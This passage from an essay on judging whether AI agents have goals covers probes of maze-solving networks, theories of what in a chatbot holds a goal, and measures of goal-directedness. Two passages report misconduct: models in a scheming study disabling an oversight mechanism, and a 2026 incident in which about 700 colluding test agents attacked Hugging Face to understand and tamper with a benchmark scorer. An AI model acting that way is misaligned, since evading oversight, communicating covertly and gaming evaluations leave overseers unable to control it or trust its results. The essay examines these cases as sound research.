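| Dense maze (density 1.0) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The last column is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, especially where there are few walls and the results look best. On an open floor with the goal above and to the right, two of the four possible moves are correct, so many of the model's mistakes will count as correct even when judged against a badly wrong map. A useful control would be to judge the same moves against maps with errors of the same size in random directions.

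The other columns give a stronger reason to doubt that the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves. If it did, the map should predict those moves better than the true grid does, but in nearly every condition the map predicted them slightly worse. On the smallest grids, 86.6% of the moves that were wrong on the map were correct on the true grid. It is much more likely that the probe missed information the model had than that the model chose correctly by chance so often. When the researchers allowed for the maps' imprecision by considering several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the maps predicted the moves better than the true grid did, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

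The method is still valuable, but the map has to be accurate before we can use it to excuse a particular mistake, and this map was probably not accurate enough.

### Ways to misread a network

A probe can compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. If the network's activity contains the layout of a maze, a powerful enough probe could compute the way out from that layout, so its success would not show that the network had found the route. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes small, and by training the same kind of probe on the raw input or on a network with random weights for comparison. In the maze study, they also compared probes of different sizes for reading the sequence of moves. If the probes were solving the mazes themselves, the largest should have consistently done best, but it did not. Ma and Rui checked their probes on ordinary text, where the probes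 predicted a word-piece eight places ahead no better than a guess based on overall frequencies.

Researchers who change a network's activity can also end up supplying the answer themselves. Jacopin found that even random changes had the most influence just before a model produced its next word, because at that point they affect the output almost directly. Forcing a word out of a model then is weak evidence of what it was going to write. A better test is to make a small change early and see whether the system itself fills in the steps that follow, as the Sokoban network did.

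A search can also miss information that is there. The information might be spread over many layers, which would explain why none of the 456 changes to a single layer of GPT-OSS-20B had any effect. It might also be in a form that the probe can't read. The linear probe alone would have suggested that this model had almost no map. As Rajcic and Søgaard objected, a detector that works on one network may also fail on another that has the same goal.

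Another problem is that the experimenter chose the label "goal". The probe in the maze study was trained to find the square that the researchers had marked G. A model that was counting the walls, or had instructions to stay away from G, might record that square's position just as well. Researchers can check for this by changing the instructions while keeping the grid the same. If the activity the probe reads stays the same whether the model is approaching G or avoiding it, the probe has found only the square's location, and whatever makes the model approach it must be somewhere else.

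There may also be nothing to find, because a system can pursue a goal without representing it anywhere. Suppose every manager in a chain of shops has orders to charge a little less than the nearest competitor. When a national rival cuts its prices, the chain soon undercuts it everywhere. Someone watching the prices could reasonably say the chain was trying to undercut the rival, although none of the chain's documents mention the rival. A network made up of many small rules could behave the same way. Even in Sokoban, where the probes found the routes the boxes would take, nobody identified a state that represents finishing the level.

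### What a finding means on the constitutive claim

Someone who thinks that having a goal is a matter of pursuing it will not expect to find the goal itself in the network's activity. On this view, if researchers showed that GPT-OSS-20B steers by an internal record of the target square, they would have explained how it pursues the target. If they found no such record, the model would still have the goal as long as it kept finding its way around new walls to reach the target. Someone who thinks that having a goal requires representing it would take a thorough search that found no representation as strong evidence that the model lacks the goal.

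By contrast, people often deliberate and plan without any outward sign, as the novelist does when she tries out an ending in her head. On the constitutive claim, an observer who could follow this in her brain would be watching her think. The Sokoban network may allow a similar observation. One route appears in its activity, another replaces it, and the player follows the second. If this counts as considering alternatives, the probe has let researchers observe some of the planning itself. But the constitutive claim cannot settle whether it counts, for the same reason it could not settle whether comparing fares is deliberating.

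A negative finding can count more strongly against a claim that a system deliberated than against a claim that it has a goal. Suppose researchers study how a model chooses between two flights and find that it represents only one of them before it answers, and that changing its stored information about the other never affects its choice. Then it did not deliberate between them on that occasion, even if it wrote a paragraph comparing their prices. It could still have the goal of a cheap trip, and switching flights when the price of the first one rose would be evidence of that goal.

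## Judging a language-model agent

While the travel agent looks for a trip under $1,900, the same network may be helping someone else plan a $10,000 honeymoon. Anyone who says "it wants a cheap trip" therefore has to say whether "it" means the network, a character the network plays, one run of the agent, or the people who wrote the instructions.

### What has the goal

In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed the influential early view that the network behind a chatbot only plays a role. Given the start of a conversation, it continues as a suitable character would. In twenty questions, for example, a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a model may never settle on an object and just give answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the reply that names the object, the model may name a different one that fits equally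 well. Shanahan also describes such systems as playing a range of characters at once, not a single fixed one.

On the role-play view, the character wants a cheap trip and the network doesn't, just as Hamlet wants revenge and the actor playing him doesn't. But the actor only pretends to kill Claudius, while the travel agent really spends the user's money. Something is steering towards a real trip within a real budget, whatever part the network is playing. The role-play view is more useful as a warning that the network would steer towards an expensive trip if the prompt called for a character who wanted one.

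Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report a growing recognition that this picture understates the importance of the characters a model plays. Developers train a model to play one helpful assistant by default, and researchers have found directions in a network's activity that correspond to character traits. Models that researchers trained to write insecure code also began to behave badly in unrelated conversations, as if the training had selected a wicked character. A goal might therefore belong to a character that reappears whenever the model runs, or to a character within a single run. Beckmann and Butlin take both possibilities seriously.

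In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that people are talking to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A quasi-agent behaves as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it really has them. Beckmann and Butlin explain why he rejects two obvious candidates for the quasi-agent, the model and the hardware. The model is an abstract function that does not change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between contexts to fit one coherent set of desires. As for the hardware, a machine in New York may process one message and a machine in Texas the next, and each machine also handles other people's conversations.

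A better candidate is the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines do the work. Philosophers call this a virtual instance. Chalmers prefers the conversation's "thread", which continues even if a different model takes over partway through. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats his comparison with an online shopping cart, which remains one cart even though many machines around the world maintain it. If a travel service sends easy steps to a cheaper model and hard ones to a stronger model, there is one agent on the thread view and two on the virtual instance view. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that all this concerns the mechanics of conversations and leaves out experience. That is a fair objection to an account of what it is to talk to someone, but it matters less for deciding what is trying to stay within a budget.

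The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that no lasting individual takes part on the model's side of a conversation. Ten replies might come from ten data centres, and in his view only the written record connects them, much as clinical notes connect a doctor with the colleague who takes over her patient. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that two copies of one model are more like a doctor and her exact duplicate, with all the same memories.

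Beckmann and Butlin reply that the steps share much more than a written record. As a model processes each piece of text, it stores numbers that later steps can use, and a mechanism called attention picks out the relevant ones. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and in their count each layer has 8 such channels. By the 101st piece of text, the model can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections to earlier pieces, each carrying 128 numbers. This doesn't settle the matter, because the same model could recompute the stored numbers from the text if someone deleted them. Birch can still say that only the written record and the model connect the steps.

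A goal can persist through weaker connections over time than a person can. If a day nurse and a night nurse both follow an instruction on a chart to keep a patient's fever down, the treatment has the same aim all week. The travel agent's harness shortens the text when it grows too long, so to tell whether the goal has survived, a judge should check that the shorter version still includes the budget.

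Keeling and Street locate a chatbot's character in the exchange between user and model, as each tries to predict the other. They think it plausible that the character has beliefs and desires, because attributing them to it predicts its behavior efficiently, which is Dennett's test for a real pattern. But when Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen in a game of Dungeons & Dragons, an observer could also predict her moves by attributing desires to the Queen. Keeling and Street deny that the Queen has a mind, since Roberta's mind explains the game more simply. They argue that a chatbot's character is different, which seems reasonable if Chalmers is right that the model behind it has no coherent desires. Their account suits a companion chatbot better than a travel-booking agent, which may exchange one message with its user and three hundred with airline systems.

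The goal may also belong to the people who write the agent's instructions. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which suggests that the goal is the user's. The company that runs the agent may also give it instructions. Suppose the company behind the travel agent has told it to favour a partner hotel that costs $30 a night more than an equally good one across the street. If the agent books the partner hotel whenever the total stays under $1,900, its behaviour is directed at the company's goal as well as the user's. A judge can check this by removing the company's instruction and seeing whether the booking changes.

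For a claim about one trip, the best candidate for what has the goal is the run together with its instructions and tools, because this combination would behave differently if the budget changed. List similarly attributes free will to the whole AI system, not to the computer that runs it. A claim that a certain model is careless about budgets is about a pattern across runs, so one bad booking is very little evidence for it.

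### How hard a model tries

A travel agent that goes over budget may not care about the budget, or it may be bad at arithmetic. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that ability can distort behavioural measures of goals in this way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how far a model uses the abilities it has. Their score is

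GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R_c is the result it would get if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means that the model does as well as it can, even if it does badly.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. The researchers separately asked the model to estimate the height of a single block, to see how accurate it could be when that was its only task. They then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy.

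With four blocks to choose from, two picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose that a model's measuring skill would get it 16.8 cm, and that it actually averages 16.2 cm. Its score is then 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. (These two results are invented.)

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, running each one 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but took no more. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the other models when it also had to work out which tower to build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to fully using their abilities.

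The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked in a similar order on a test of persistence, in which a tower of 15 blocks fell partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests the score reflects something about the model and not just about one task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do.

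A low score does not show that a model lacks the goal. Everitt and colleagues tested only the goal in the prompt, but developers also train models to give short answers and finish promptly, and they acknowledge that this training could compete with careful measuring. Someone who checks her work when she has one sum to do but not when she has fifty still wants the right answers, but she also wants to finish. A high number of measurements is not always a sign of effort either, because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action.

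Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, but they accept that this approach could in theory avoid blaming a system for what it cannot do. The approach also adapts easily to the travel agent. A judge can ask the agent what one fare costs with a suitcase, then see whether it includes the baggage fee when it plans a whole trip. If the agent always gets the fee right when asked about a single fare but leaves it out of half its bookings, poor arithmetic does not explain the omissions. The eight models are now well behind the best available, so their scores don't indicate what current agents would do, but the code for the tests is public.

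### Whether preferences survive rewording

If an agent prefers the Friday flight only when it comes first in the list, its choice depends more on the order of the list than on the flight. Researchers disagree about how much the presentation of options affects models' choices. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders and combining the answers. They found that the choices of more capable models fitted a single ranking better. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' answers to questions about values and preferences were highly unstable when the questions were presented differently.

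Both findings can be correct. Suppose an agent picks flight A 80% of the time when A is listed first and 40% of the time when it is listed second. The average is 60%, which looks like a mild preference for A and could fit into a consistent ranking of many flights. But moving A from first to second lowers its share by 40 points, while the average is only 10 points above an even split. A judge should therefore report the result for each order as well as the average.

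The influence of position or wording matters less when the options are equally good. Shoppers who choose among identical stockings by their position may still refuse to pay double for a pair, and an agent that chooses between two equally good flights by their position may still have the goal of a cheap trip. It would be more worrying if rewording the request made the agent accept a fare $300 higher. The judge should also vary the wording of text the agent reads during the task, such as hotel descriptions, because Beckmann and Butlin cite several studies from 2025 and 2026 in which prompts radically changed a model's behaviour. An agent that abandons the budget after reading an enthusiastic advertisement either had only a weak goal of keeping to it or lost that goal when it read the advertisement.

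To claim that an agent is trying to book a trip, it is enough for that goal to stay stable within one run. The claim that a model has preferences of its own needs broader stability, because those preferences should show up in different conversations with different instructions. Evidence that a model's values change with the format of a question counts against its having preferences of its own, but has little bearing on whether an agent is trying to book a trip.

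### The dispute over mental language

Some philosophers think that language models can literally have beliefs and desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for two things: inner representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions in several theories of representation, including theories based on the information a state carries and others based on its causes, structure or function. The dispositions need separate evidence, because something can represent the world without acting, as an atlas does. Tests like those of Everitt and colleagues could provide some of that evidence.

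List defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to achieve or as rankings of such states. A critic may object that a model which tells different users different things has no stable beliefs or desires. List replies, following Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that a system trained only to predict text might still develop states that play the role of beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. Whether a given model has done so is then largely an experimental question.

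Another objection is that talking as if AI systems had goals is useful, but they are really only carrying out algorithms. List answers that describing a system by its algorithm doesn't make a description of its goals false, much as Malcolm's critics argued about the man on the ladder. He adds that if we need to mention a system's goals to explain what it does, this is good evidence that the goals are real, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence for gravity.

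Unlike Dennett, List treats a successful explanation as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. He compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but isn't itself the ability to drive. An explanation can succeed and still be wrong, so it has to be compared with its rivals. For centuries, astronomers predicted the positions of the planets quite well by assuming that they moved on circles carried round by other circles, even though no such circles existed.

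*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues more modestly that everyday practice gives us some reason to attribute undemanding mental states, such as knowledge, beliefs and desires, to language models unless we find evidence against doing so. It argues that we should be more careful about attributing consciousness.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are much warier of mental language in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They examine claims that AI systems are "scheming", or covertly and strategically pursuing goals their developers do not want, and compare these claims with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers who had raised the animals like children collected such stories, and by 1978 many experts thought a breakthrough was close.

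The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to prove that his chimpanzee Nim could use language, and he recorded and counted everything Nim signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long and repeated "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you" in no particular order. Terrace suggested that Nim had learned to keep signing until the treat arrived. Funding for the research collapsed after he published his results.

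Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming similarly relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, and fails to specify clearly what would count as scheming or what else might explain the behaviour. In one study they review, researchers told models to achieve their goal "at all costs" and then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Some of the models disabled an oversight mechanism. They may have been scheming, or they may have been following an emphatic instruction. The obvious control is to remove the emphasis and measure how often the models still disable the mechanism.

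Defenders of literal attribution can point out that Terrace denied Nim was forming sentences but still explained his signing by a goal, which was to get an orange. So the history of ape-language research is a good reason to distrust claims about sophisticated abilities, but a much weaker reason to distrust claims about simple goals. Summerfield and colleagues accept that agents can form goals nobody gave them, such as downloading software to finish a coding task, and they say they are not dismissing the idea of scheming.

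They can reply that which goal a system has matters as much as whether it has one. "Nim wants an orange" and "Nim wants to tell me about the orange" both attribute a goal, and the researchers mistakenly accepted the second without testing it against the first. Likewise, "the model is trying to finish its task" and "the model is trying to deceive its developers" call for very different responses from the developers. List's test cannot distinguish them until someone finds a situation in which they predict different behaviour. On this point, the two sides disagree mainly about whether to use mental words before those tests are done.

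### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked the AI company Hugging Face, although their tasks did not include this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI said the agents did it to steal solutions to the benchmark.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then sent investigators to OpenAI together with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that decided whether an agent had passed, and not by a wish to steal answers. About 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.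 Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake.

The evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The investigators looked in the written reasoning to find out why each agent had joined (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick it or tamper with it. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources.

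Written reasoning can misrepresent what produced a choice, but the agents' actions support the same conclusion. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers themselves, so most of them had little to gain from stealing answers. They went on because they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answers illegitimately. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check. Like the man who returns a jacket after misreading his bank statement, the agents acted in a way that makes sense only given their mistake. Their goal and this false belief together explain much behaviour that would otherwise be puzzling.

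The messages are also better evidence than private reasoning would be, because they helped to organise the work. When one agent assigned a task to another, which then carried it out, the message was part of the work and not just a comment on it.

This comes closer to what Summerfield and colleagues ask for than a set of striking quotations would. The investigators had a large record and considered a rival motive. But they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable, and the record missed a small part of the activity. A more direct test would be to give fresh agents the same impossible tasks in a secure copy of the setting and convince half of them that the scorer checks only the answer. If METR is right, the convinced half should lose most of their interest in the scorer.

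It is less clear what had the motive. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or deliberately ended their runs, to gather information for the others. An agent that wanted only to pass its own task would not do this. Either these agents had adopted the aim of helping the group, or the group as a whole had that aim. No single network had it, because at least two models took part. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

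METR's finding also doesn't explain why these agents went so far to pass a test. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask how the "motives" arose from training and deployment. The quotation marks are a reasonable precaution, but the claim about the scorer concerns only what the agents' behaviour was directed at, so it could be true whether or not the agents felt anything.

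### The travel agent under each criterion

The claim to judge is that one run of the travel agent, with its instructions and tools, has the goal of booking a complete trip for under $1,900. Suppose it finds another flight when the cheap one sells out, stops searching if the user says the trip is already booked, and becomes stricter about price if the user lowers the budget. Suppose also that it does this regardless of the order in which the flights appear.

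These facts would not show that the agent intends to take the Friday flight or that it deliberated about Thursday, since each claim needs its own tests. They also would not show that the goal originated with the agent, since the user supplied it.

| Criterion | Does the agent have the goal? | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural: the right behaviour across circumstances | Yes | New situations in which it stops adjusting its choices to the budget |
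| Functional: a state that plays the role of a desire | Probably, because the budget seems to combine with fares and dates to govern what it does next | Finding that stored itineraries, or a clerk, produced the choices |
| Inner-state: a representation of the goal that guides action | Yes if the text of the prompt counts as part of the agent; undecided if the representation must be inside the network | Changing the network's record of the budget and seeing whether its choices follow |
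| Inner-state: understanding or a conscious desire | Not established | Evidence of understanding or consciousness, which none of these tests provides |
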